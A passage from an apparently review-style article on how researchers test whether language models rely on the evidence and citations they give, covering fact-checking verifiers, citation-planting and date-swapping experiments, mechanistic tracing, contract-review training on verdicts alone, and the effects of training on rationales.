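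The full collections caused the opposite problem. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", the system got 49 right with the small collections but only 14 with the full ones. Most passages in the small collections were unrelated to these claims, whereas the full collections contained whole articles on the subject. In 48 of the 51 errors with the full collections, the verifier answered "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new passages justified any of those verdicts, so a few may rest on evidence the annotators missed.

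All these figures come from one fairly small model, tested on claims the researchers had also used while developing the system. The results are also noisy: in a repeat of the small-collection test, the verifier changed 20 of its 293 verdicts, although its input was identical. But the 56 errors are too many for that noise to explain, so the verifier can reach the wrong verdict even with the right evidence.

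### What a fall in accuracy establishes

The loss of 27 correct verdicts on AVeriTeC almost certainly means the passages affected Claude's answers, but it doesn't show that Claude reasons correctly from good evidence. A program that never uses the claim could produce the same pattern. For example, it could answer "refuted" whenever the evidence contains the word "hoax", and "not enough information" otherwise. Given 100 false claims, 70 of them with a leaked snippet containing that word, it would get 70 right. With irrelevant passages it would get none right, which is a larger drop than Claude's. Given the snippet about the woman on the desert island, it would also wrongly answer "refuted" to the claim that somebody had made the story up.

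A high evidence-only score shows that the evidence contains clues to the verdict that work without the claim. A high claim-only score shows that the claim's wording or the model's prior knowledge can help predict the verdict without the evidence. In both cases, a model given both inputs may still compare them properly.

A more direct test, using the bridge example, is to change the date in only the claim or only the document. A verifier that compares the two should change its verdict in both cases, while a model that answers from what it learned in training would keep its verdict when only the document changes. A program that looks for the word "hoax" would give every pair the same verdict. Usmanova and colleagues did not run this test on Claude, so its 55 correct verdicts with annotated evidence could rest on that evidence, on what it learned in training, or on both.

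## Cited passages: testing whether a model used what it cites

When a language model answers a question and cites a passage, the passage may support the answer without having influenced it. Most tests for this concern question answering, where a search component typically retrieves about five numbered passages and the model writes an answer with citations such as [2]. The same doubt applies to a classifier that quotes evidence, but the tests need some changes to work for classification.

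### Support and reliance

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. A model has two documents, one naming Berlin as the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is correct because that document supports the answer. But the model may have recalled the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed, which is called post-rationalization. The output would look the same in both cases. A model that matched only the word "Berlin" might even cite the nightlife document.

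Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. This is stricter than the usual sense of "faithful", which requires only the influence.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes models that write citations along with the text from systems that add citations to a finished draft. Sources that a system looks for only after finishing the draft cannot have influenced it. Writing the text and citations together makes such influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

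### Planting words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. The model answers a question from the retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of a cited statement into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

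They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to cite sources. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model correctly named Carl Weathers and cited two documents. The researchers then added his name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the two original documents.

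Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936) when the words were planted in a random document. The rate was 57 per cent (273 of 476) for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent (290 of 525) for documents it had cited for something else. These rates exclude the 30 to 37 per cent of cases in which the original statement did not reappear. Counting those cases as failed plantings would lower the rates to 9, 39 and 35 per cent.

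Command R+ could give several citations for one statement, so the altered document only had to appear among them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the baseline model.

Their program takes the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence and adds them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. After the second run, it finds the sentence closest in wording to the original and checks its citation.

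One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The baseline model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

The table gives the share of citations that moved, for the baseline and for three models that other researchers had trained from it.

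| Dataset | Source of passages | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline's Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot say whether its different source texts or its longer answers explain this.

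### The same passages without the planted words

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the result of an unedited control:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control rate for the results in the table is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose a passage that this answer did not cite for that sentence.

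In another variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The baseline model cited it in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, which looks like widespread post-rationalization.

But the control rate in this variant is 100 per cent, because the original answer cited all of these passages. On RAGTruth, for example, the model cited the passage in all 623 cases without the planted words and in 558 with them. The attributable rate is therefore negative on every dataset, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When the control starts at 100 per cent, any change in the answer can only lower the rate, so the negative values don't mean that planting discourages citation.

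The effect of planting reappears when the count includes only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words. The attributable rates are then 10.6 to 19.7 per cent, but only RAGTruth (10.6 per cent) has enough questions for a reliable estimate. The control invalidates the figures of 79 to 90 per cent but doesn't show that the citations were faithful. It doesn't invalidate the 55 per cent figure for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement.

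Khan and Bhuyan also tried replacing an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. This changes both the passage and the words, so they needed a control that replaced the passage without planting any words. In that control, the four models cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so almost all of the effect in this variant came from the planted words.

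### Rewarding correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search used reinforcement learning to train the baseline model further, rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. R-Search also rewarded steps in the model's search. None of the three rewarded citing the right passage.

This training brought no measurable improvement in the planting test. Some results were above the baseline and others below it, and the only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

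The design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. On NQ, a shift of that size would halve the baseline rate, so the design could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

Developers had also trained the three models to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages to keep the comparison fair. The models' citations might change when they can search. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the baseline, so the two rates come from partly different questions.

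### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan treat a moved citation as post-rationalization, but they acknowledge that it could also be a reasonable response to the altered passage. After planting, that passage contains part of the answer, and their prompt told the model to answer from the passages. In the Joker example, the cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, it comes close to stating the answer. The passage about Ledger is still the better source because it names the film, but the moved citation is at least partly reasonable. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many moved citations were like this.

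Wallat and colleagues examined this possibility in the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). When they gave Command R+ only an altered document that it had cited, it produced the original statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent when it had documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain enough information for the answer.

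That seems likely, but the model could have produced some of these statements from memory. Running the test on the same documents without the planted words would have shown how often it did. In most cases, the model also didn't produce the statement again when given the originally cited documents, so the test is only a rough measure of what a document contains.

Even when the citation moves unreasonably, the move shows only what the citation responds to. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the right passage in both runs and then chosen the citation by matching words, in which case the answer did depend on the retrieved text and only the citation was wrong. Or the model may have produced the name from memory both times. The planting test gives the same result in either case.

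A citation can also stay in place and still be unfaithful. A model that answers "Berlin" from memory and then carefully picks the document naming the capital would pass the planting test. So the baseline's 14 per cent on NQ is not an estimate of how many of its citations are unfaithful in normal use, although Khan and Bhuyan describe it that way. The true share could be higher or lower.

### Changing a fact in the passages

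In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test a model's answers instead of its citations. They take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. A model that repeats the false value used the passages, while one that gives the original value relied on memory. One model followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967. The same model still dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977, even though the altered passages gave 1952 and it cited three of them.

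Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers with a clear result came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B, the baseline in the planting experiments, answered from memory in 8.2 per cent of these cases (35 of 426) and followed the altered passages in the rest. The planting experiments used different questions, so their percentage is not directly comparable with this one. But a model can evidently depend on the passages for most of its answers even when a few planted words can change what it cites.

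The answers from memory usually had citations too. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these answers did, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original date. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The rate was also higher when the false date was less believable, rising from 4.6 per cent when the date moved by two to five years to 16.3 per cent when it moved by 120 to 200 years. The higher figure partly reflects good judgement, since it is reasonable to reject an absurd date.

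Contradictions between the passages and the model's memory are also unusual. Of the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages, it followed the altered passages for 191. The passages can therefore override its memory, but this result doesn't show which source the model uses when the two agree, as in the Berlin example.

Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a statement. These programs did no better than chance at telling answers recalled from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They explain that a post-rationalized citation agrees with the answer, so a support check has nothing to find. That is true of the Berlin example, but it cannot explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so the answers from memory conflicted with the passages they cited.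 A program that reliably compared dates would have detected the conflict. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in these particular programs. Even a perfect support check could not establish that a model relied on the passage it cites, as the Berlin example shows.

### How a model forms a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an unrelated one. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the supporting document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory.

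They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop, which ends the sentence:

score = (preference after patching − preference with unrelated document) / (preference with supporting document − preference with unrelated document)

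In an invented example, the preference is 4 with the supporting document and −2 with the unrelated one, a difference of 6. If copying one component's values into the unrelated run raises the preference from −2 to −1, that component accounts for 1/6 of the difference, so its score is about 0.17.

Van Dort and Heuss found that many components contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single component could remove more than 60 per cent of the effect, but none could produce most of it alone. An early step matches the subject of the question with the same name in the document. The word "Uganda" appears in the question in both runs, yet copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values evidently carried information about whether the document also mentioned Uganda.

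They describe this matching as a shallow shortcut. Their comparison could hardly have shown anything deeper, because the unrelated documents were randomly chosen facts about other subjects, and the name alone was enough to tell them from the related ones. A document about Uganda's currency would have better tested whether the model checks for the relevant fact.

Van Dort and Heuss also found that the internal values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences on citing. They had expected these values to be among the strongest if citing depended on using the document to form the answer. Strengthening the components involved in citing by a fifth restored over 90 per cent of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which supports their suggestion that citing can run alongside answering as a separate process.

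Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still overlap. They also traced the citing process in only one model, with one document at a time. Matching names could explain why planted words change citations, but nobody has traced that effect inside Qwen2.5-7B.

### Testing a classifier's evidence

A verdict such as "refuted" has no useful words to plant in a passage, so a tester would have to plant words from the claim. Suppose a classifier labels the claim "the bridge opened in 1932" as supported and cites a passage that gives the date. The tester could add "the bridge opened" to an uncited passage about the river and run the classifier again. The tester would leave out the date because it would turn the river passage into real evidence. If the verdict stays the same and the citation moves to the river passage, the classifier's choice of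 citation depends more on the claim's wording than on the evidence. The control is the same river passage without the added words.

This would test how the classifier chooses its evidence, but not whether the verdict depends on it. For that, Deng and colleagues remove the sentences that a fact-checking model cites, ask for a new verdict, remove any newly cited sentences, and repeat. If *a*₀ is the accuracy before any removal and *a*₁ the accuracy after one round, scored against the original labels, then:

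immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a sensitivity of 0.25. For claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", a model that relied only on the cited sentences would change its verdict and score 1. On Wikipedia claims, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept its verdict round after round. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory, but the remaining text may sometimes have contained other good evidence. They point out that annotators of such datasets mark enough sentences to settle a claim, not every sentence that could settle it.

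Removing evidence from a text can reveal that a model relies on memory, even when changing the facts in the text does not. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, had three commercial models label short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, no model gave the remembered label. Other texts gave no relevant information, such as one saying only that the person had joined a community choir, so the correct label was "cannot determine". On these texts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had an invented name. Of its unsupported labels for occupation, age and country, 98.6 per cent were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopaedia would not have exposed the problem.

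## Contract review: evidence from models trained on verdicts alone

Businesses that review contracts often record each decision but not the clauses behind it, so a developer automating the work has plenty of verdicts to train on but no evidence annotation. Nayakanti and colleagues measured how well a model trained on verdicts alone can quote the relevant clauses. They took a dataset with human-marked evidence, hid the marks during training, and used them only to score the results.

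Koreeda and Manning (2021) built the dataset, *ContractNLI*, from 607 non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts that oblige somebody to keep information secret. They wrote 17 statements and had annotators check every contract against all of them. One statement is that the recipient may share some confidential information with its employees, and another is that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. The verdict for each statement is "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned".

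For the first two verdicts, annotators also marked the relevant spans, each a sentence or one item in a list. The marked spans had to make sense without the rest of the contract, so an annotator who marked "(ii) its employees" also had to mark the sentence that introduces the list. Contracts tend to state a general rule and then make exceptions. A clause may forbid disclosure to anybody "except its employees", which supports the statement about employees. In some contracts the exception is pages away from the rule, and quoting only the rule would suggest the wrong verdict.

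The training set has 423 contracts and 7,191 verdicts. A contract has about 78 spans on average, so deciding whether each span is evidence for every statement would take 559,215 decisions. The extra work is less than that, since annotators select a few spans instead of ruling on each one, and they must read the contract for the verdict anyway. But a business already has its verdicts, and somebody would have to go back through every contract to annotate the evidence.

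### Two ways to train on verdicts

Nayakanti and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, in two ways. Both methods used one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model.

In label-only training, the model receives a contract and a statement and learns to output the recorded verdict. The researchers left the request for evidence out of this training prompt because including it would have trained the model to ignore such requests.

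The alternative, which can be called filtered-reasoning training, has four steps:

1. Qwen and a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, each answer every training question with some reasoning, a verdict and quotations. Where a model's verdict is wrong, Qwen writes 32 more answers and Gemma eight.
2. A program discards every answer whose verdict differs from the recorded one. At least one answer survives for 6,938 of the 7,191 questions.
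3. The program looks for each quotation in the contract. An exact match scores 3, and a match apart from spacing and punctuation scores 2. A quotation scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of its content words appear in one continuous stretch, and 0 if the program cannot find it. The answer's score is the average for its quotations, divided by 3.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the training example. Ties go to Qwen's own answers.

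An answer with one exact quotation and another that scores 1 would get 0.67, so it would lose to an answer whose only quotation is exact. The quotation scores decided the winner for only 22 per cent of the questions, because the best answers usually tied. Qwen generated four fifths of the final examples.

Neither filter checks whether a quotation is relevant to the statement.

### Verdict accuracy and span F1

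The test set has 123 contracts and 2,091 verdicts. To score evidence, Nayakanti and colleagues gave all the models the same prompt, asking for a verdict, a short explanation and word-for-word quotations. The label-only model supplied quotations for 93.4 per cent of the 1,188 test questions that have marked evidence.

Span F1 measures how well the quotations match the marked spans. Suppose annotators marked two spans for the statement about employees: the sentence introducing a list of permitted recipients, and the list item that names employees. A model quotes the list item and an irrelevant sentence about returning documents. That is one correct span, one wrong span and one missed span:

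span F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50

Nayakanti and colleagues calculate the published scores by adding up the spans from all 1,188 questions and then applying the formula. The untrained model gave 844 correct spans and 173 wrong ones, and missed 1,560, so its score is 1,688 / 3,421, or 0.493.

| | Untrained | Filtered reasoning | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|
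| Verdict accuracy | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.896 |
| Span F1 | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.564 |
| Share of quoted spans that were correct | 83.0% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Share of marked spans found | 35.1% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| Questions with only verbatim quotations | 59.7% | 70.1% | 72.9% |

Both methods improved the evidence by more than chance variation between test questions would explain. Their span F1 scores differ by 0.009, which is too small to show which is better. Label-only training produced far better verdicts and took 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 9.7 hours for the other method.

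Most of the errors are omissions. Annotators marked about two spans per question, while the models usually gave one quotation, so even the trained models missed nearly 60 per cent of the marked spans. A reader would typically see a relevant clause but might miss an exception to it.

Training on the annotations appears to make models much better at finding evidence. One of Koreeda and Manning's systems, which learned from the marked spans, could find 80 per cent of those in the test contracts, with about 86 per cent of its selections correct. The label-only model found 41.5 per cent. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough, because Koreeda and Manning's system scores every span and the researchers can choose how many to accept, whereas Nayakanti and colleagues' prompt asked for concise evidence. The annotations seem to matter less for verdicts. Koreeda and Manning's most accurate system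 reached 0.892, almost the same as the label-only model, even though their system was built on a much older language model.

### An uneven comparison

The ten-point gap in verdict accuracy partly reflects unequal training data. Label-only training used 6,477 examples and filtered-reasoning training used 6,251. The missing examples were also the hardest, because the verdict filter dropped a question only when every attempt at it had failed. The dropped questions were concentrated on three of the 17 statements, where the label-only model led by 21 percentage points, compared with about 8 on the other 14.

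Unreadable answers made a smaller difference. The scoring program could not extract a verdict from 39 of the filtered-reasoning model's answers and counted them as wrong, while it could read every answer from the label-only model. Excluding those questions reduces the gap from 9.9 points to 8.5.

Each method had only one main training run on one dataset, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with a different random starting point. Another run, with two passes through the filtered examples, reached 0.796 accuracy, which suggests longer training would not have closed the gap.

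The authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that could profit from models trained on verdicts businesses already have, but they report disappointing results. Before training, they set targets of 0.85 for accuracy, 70 per cent for verbatim quotation and 0.60 for span F1. The more elaborate of their two methods met only the quotation target, and the other also missed the target for span F1.

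### How better verdicts raise the evidence score

Training on verdicts alone can raise a model's span F1 without making it better at choosing clauses, because the prompt requires it to quote nothing when its verdict is "not mentioned". Suppose the untrained model wrongly gives that verdict on the statement about employees. It returns no evidence and misses both marked spans. If training corrects the verdict, the model may now quote a clause that it could have found before training, and its span F1 rises.

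Pruthi and colleagues saw this effect in their verdict-first system, whose evidence component receives the verdict as an input. On news sentences that might contain propaganda, replacing the system's verdicts with the correct ones raised its evidence score from 41.2 to 45.0 out of 100. On film reviews, where 93 per cent of its verdicts were already right, the score rose only from 46.3 to 46.8.

Nayakanti and colleagues think the label-only model gave more correct evidence because its verdicts improved. Their figures suggest that better verdicts explain at most half of the gain. Label-only training corrected a net 36 verdicts among the 1,188 questions with marked evidence. With about two marked spans per question, those corrections could add roughly 70 correct spans, but the total rose by 154. The label-only model also gave quotations for slightly fewer of these questions than the untrained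 model (93.4 against 96.5 per cent), although better verdicts should have led to more.

So the quotations themselves must have improved. Among the questions where a model quoted anything, the share with only verbatim quotations rose from 61.8 to 78.0 per cent. It isn't clear why training on bare verdicts would make a model copy more accurately. The filtered-reasoning model's improvement is easier to understand, because it trained on examples with mostly exact quotations. It got nine fewer verdicts right on these questions but still found 143 more marked spans.

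None of these scores measure whether the verdicts depended on the quoted clauses. The model gives its verdict before the quotations, so the quotations can influence the verdict only if the model has already copied the clauses into its preliminary reasoning. The label-only model's accuracy was 0.899 when the prompt asked for no evidence and 0.896 when it had to quote. The model evidently doesn't need to write out evidence to reach its verdicts, though it may still rely on those clauses when it reads the contract. Removing the quoted clauses and asking again, as Deng and colleagues did in fact-checking, would help settle whether it does.

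### Why accuracy and evidence rank systems differently

Nayakanti and colleagues also tested Gemma and two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without training them on the contracts.

| System | Verdict accuracy | Span F1 | Only verbatim quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, label-only | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Qwen, filtered reasoning | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |
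| Gemma | 0.786 | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |

GPT-5.2 ranks second in accuracy, but its span F1 is no better than the untrained Qwen's, and it quotes verbatim least often. Gemma has the best evidence but only the fourth-best accuracy. Six systems are too few to estimate a general relationship between accuracy and evidence quality, but they show that a buyer who chose on accuracy alone could get poor quotations.

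The rankings differ partly because the two scores cover different questions. Accuracy counts all 2,091 verdicts, while span F1 leaves out the 903 questions whose correct verdict is "not mentioned". Most of the improvement in accuracy came from those 903 questions. Label-only training raised the number of correct verdicts by 311, 275 of them on those questions. Filtered reasoning raised it by 104, with 113 more on those questions and nine fewer on the rest.

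Span F1 therefore leaves out some evidence that would mislead readers. A model that wrongly decides that a contract supports a statement will usually quote a clause that does not support it. The untrained model failed on 370 of the 903 questions and the label-only model on 95, so label-only training probably removed a lot of this misleading evidence.

A model can also get many verdicts right without finding any evidence, because every contract is tested against the same 17 statements. Nayakanti and colleagues built a control that never sees the contract and predicts the verdict only from which statement is being tested. It scored 0.659, compared with 0.463 for always giving the most common verdict. The untrained Qwen, given the whole contract, scored only nine points higher than the control.

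Koreeda and Manning had already found that their models could treat the statements as 17 separate tasks. They replaced the wording of each statement with an arbitrary symbol, so a model had to learn from the training verdicts what each symbol stood for. Accuracy fell only from 0.875 to 0.849 for the larger of the two models they tested. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model could judge a new statement.

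Knowing the usual verdict for each statement explains less than half of the gain from filtered reasoning. Nayakanti and colleagues corrected the untrained model's verdicts using only its typical errors on each statement in the training set, and this recovered 37 per cent of the gain. The label-only model scored 0.896, too far above 0.659 to have relied on the usual verdicts alone. It most likely used the contracts, but it may also have memorised some of the answers, since the dataset has been public since 2021.

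### A few annotations or none

Pruthi and colleagues argued in 2020 that learning to extract evidence requires at least some annotation, because a model cannot learn from verdicts alone that a word such as "horror" may predict the verdict without being evidence for it. They trained on 25,000 labelled film reviews and another 1,200 with marked evidence. The best method they tried without the marks picked the words with the highest attention weights and scored a word-level F1 of 27.7 out of 100. Their own system, which used the marks, scored 46.3. About a hundred marked reviews were enough for a substantial gain.

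Evidence improved without annotation in the contract results, but this need not contradict the earlier finding, because Qwen could already identify some evidence. It had a span F1 of 0.493 before it trained on any contracts, and its prompt described what counts as evidence. Its earlier training had probably also taught it a good deal about what people accept as support. Pruthi and colleagues used BERT, which cannot follow instructions in a prompt and had to learn what counted as evidence from the annotators' marks.

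The argument about "horror" still applies to what causes the verdict. If a law firm's standard template usually permits copying, a model trained only on labels could learn to recognise the template and base its verdict on that. When asked for evidence, the model could still quote the clause about copies and get a high span F1.

Training a model on labels alone can also stop it from explaining its predictions reliably. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, call this "explanation collapse" and warn of it in their work on records from tables, such as loan applications. The contract model avoided this, at least for quotations. It may have helped that its training prompt left out the request for evidence and that copying a clause is easier than composing an explanation, but nobody has tested either idea.

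### Does training on explanations improve verdicts?

Models trained on quotations and reasoning gave less accurate verdicts on contracts than models trained on labels alone. Studies of training on written explanations, usually called rationales, have found that they can raise or lower accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 tasks, with and without a rationale before each answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of four sets of mathematics problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly ones that involve judging language, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

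The content of the rationales seems to have caused the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the label-only level. They also examined 100 cases in which only the model trained with rationales was wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 of them and made sense but missed the point in another 18. When a model reasons before it answers, mistakes like these can lead it to the wrong verdict on a case it would otherwise have got right.

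In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found similar losses on Chinese-language tasks and identified another cause. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5 after label-only training, 80.0 with the rationale before the label and 84.4 with the rationale after it. Training normally averages the error over every word the model should produce, so the label counts for very little when the rationale is long. When Shi and colleagues averaged the errors for labels and rationales separately, the score rose to 88.8, slightly above label-only training.

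The same imbalance may have limited the filtered-reasoning model for contracts. Its training examples had a median length of 312 tokens, and only a few of those tokens gave the verdict. Nayakanti and colleagues did not try weighting the verdict separately.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained a model to rate conversations, and adding explanations to the ratings gave better results in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality measure. However, they measured test loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, so it can improve even if the model gets no more answers right. Zhu and colleagues found that rationales made the model's confidence more realistic on 12 of their 18 tasks, including some where accuracy fell, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

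Shah and colleagues also got an improvement from some kinds of random word sequences that shared vocabulary with the real explanations. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, looked more closely at which parts of an explanation help. They trained a small model to decide whether a request to a chatbot was safe and then write a one-sentence reason. In other versions, they replaced the reasons in the training data.

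| What followed the verdict in training | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | – |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | None |
| A reason written for another request, with any verdict | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason written for another request with the same verdict | 81.1% | 60% |
| The reason written for this request | 82.7% | 100% |

(Accuracy is the average of the scores on safe and unsafe requests.)

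The 4.0-point gain may be an overestimate, because halving the learning rate of the model trained on verdicts alone improved it by 1.7 points, and Alderete and colleagues did not retune the model that wrote reasons. But the fixed sentence shows that extra length alone does not help. The reasons averaged only about 34 tokens, which might be why they did not crowd out the verdict as the longer Chinese rationales apparently did.

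The model writes its reason after the verdict, so the reason cannot have influenced that verdict. Training on reasons made the model's verdicts more accurate, and part of that gain appeared even when the reasons came from other requests. Better accuracy after training on reasons is therefore not evidence that the reasons show how the model decides.

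## Evidence marked by people: what it can and cannot check

The contract researchers checked quotations against the text that annotators had marked. In 2025, Elbakian and Carton did the same with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also tested whether wrong evidence tends to accompany wrong labels. If it does, a reader who spots a bad quotation has a reason to doubt the label.

The researchers drew 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence. MultiRC tests reading comprehension, and SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts. WikiAttack contains comments by Wikipedia editors, some of them personal attacks. Evidence Inference contains questions about how two treatments compared in a clinical trial, and HealthFC pairs health claims with medical studies. For the results in the table below, each prompt included two solved examples per label. The models gave a label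 alone, a label followed by quotations, or quotations followed by a label. In other conditions, the researchers pointed out the marked evidence to the models or deleted it.

| GPT-4 on | No valid quotation | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, evidence first | Evidence F1, right verdicts | Evidence F1, wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0% | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.861 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
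| SciFact | 0.3% | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack | 0.0% | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.743 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3% | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| HealthFC | 15.3% | 0.733 | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

(The quotation failures and F1 scores come from the evidence-first condition. The last two datasets have long documents, for which the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo.)

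Gemini failed to give a valid quotation for 25 per cent of the items in Evidence Inference and for less than 5 per cent in every other dataset.

GPT-4's accuracy on Evidence Inference was 7.9 points higher when it was asked for evidence first, but the two scores cover different sets of items. The evidence-first score of 0.888 is 159 correct verdicts out of 179, because it leaves out the 121 items without a valid quotation. The label-only score covers nearly all 300. To match the label-only score, GPT-4 would have needed about 83 correct verdicts on the missing items, which may have been the hardest. Gemini's gain on HealthFC, from 0.787 to 0.819, is more trustworthy because only one item is missing.

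Elbakian and Carton conclude that it does not matter whether the label or the evidence comes first. Gemini's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4 did significantly better with the label first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, by 3.6 to 5.2 points.

Wrong evidence went with wrong verdicts most clearly on SciFact and WikiAttack. Part of this link probably comes from the scoring. Annotators marked nothing in harmless comments, so if a model calls one an attack, any words it quotes count as wrong. Among GPT-4's wrong verdicts on WikiAttack, average recall was 0.92 but average precision only 0.18. Recall could be that high if comments with nothing to find count as fully covered. SciFact also has a label without marked evidence, and its scores show the same pattern. On the other three datasets, the gap in F1 between right and wrong verdicts is only 0.08 to 0.24. (Some of Gemini's F1 scores are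 higher than both the precision and the recall printed beside them, which should be impossible if all three cover the same items.)

### Quotation by newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nobody appears to have repeated the full design with current models, but later studies have tested how well models quote when they answer questions.

Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines. Eleven of the models supplied a verbatim quotation for over 90 per cent of their claims, but quotations that fully supported the claim were much less common. Claude Opus 5 gave verbatim quotations for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3 and 75.6 per cent. In one case, Claude wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the passage it quoted recommended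 aspirin without giving a starting date.

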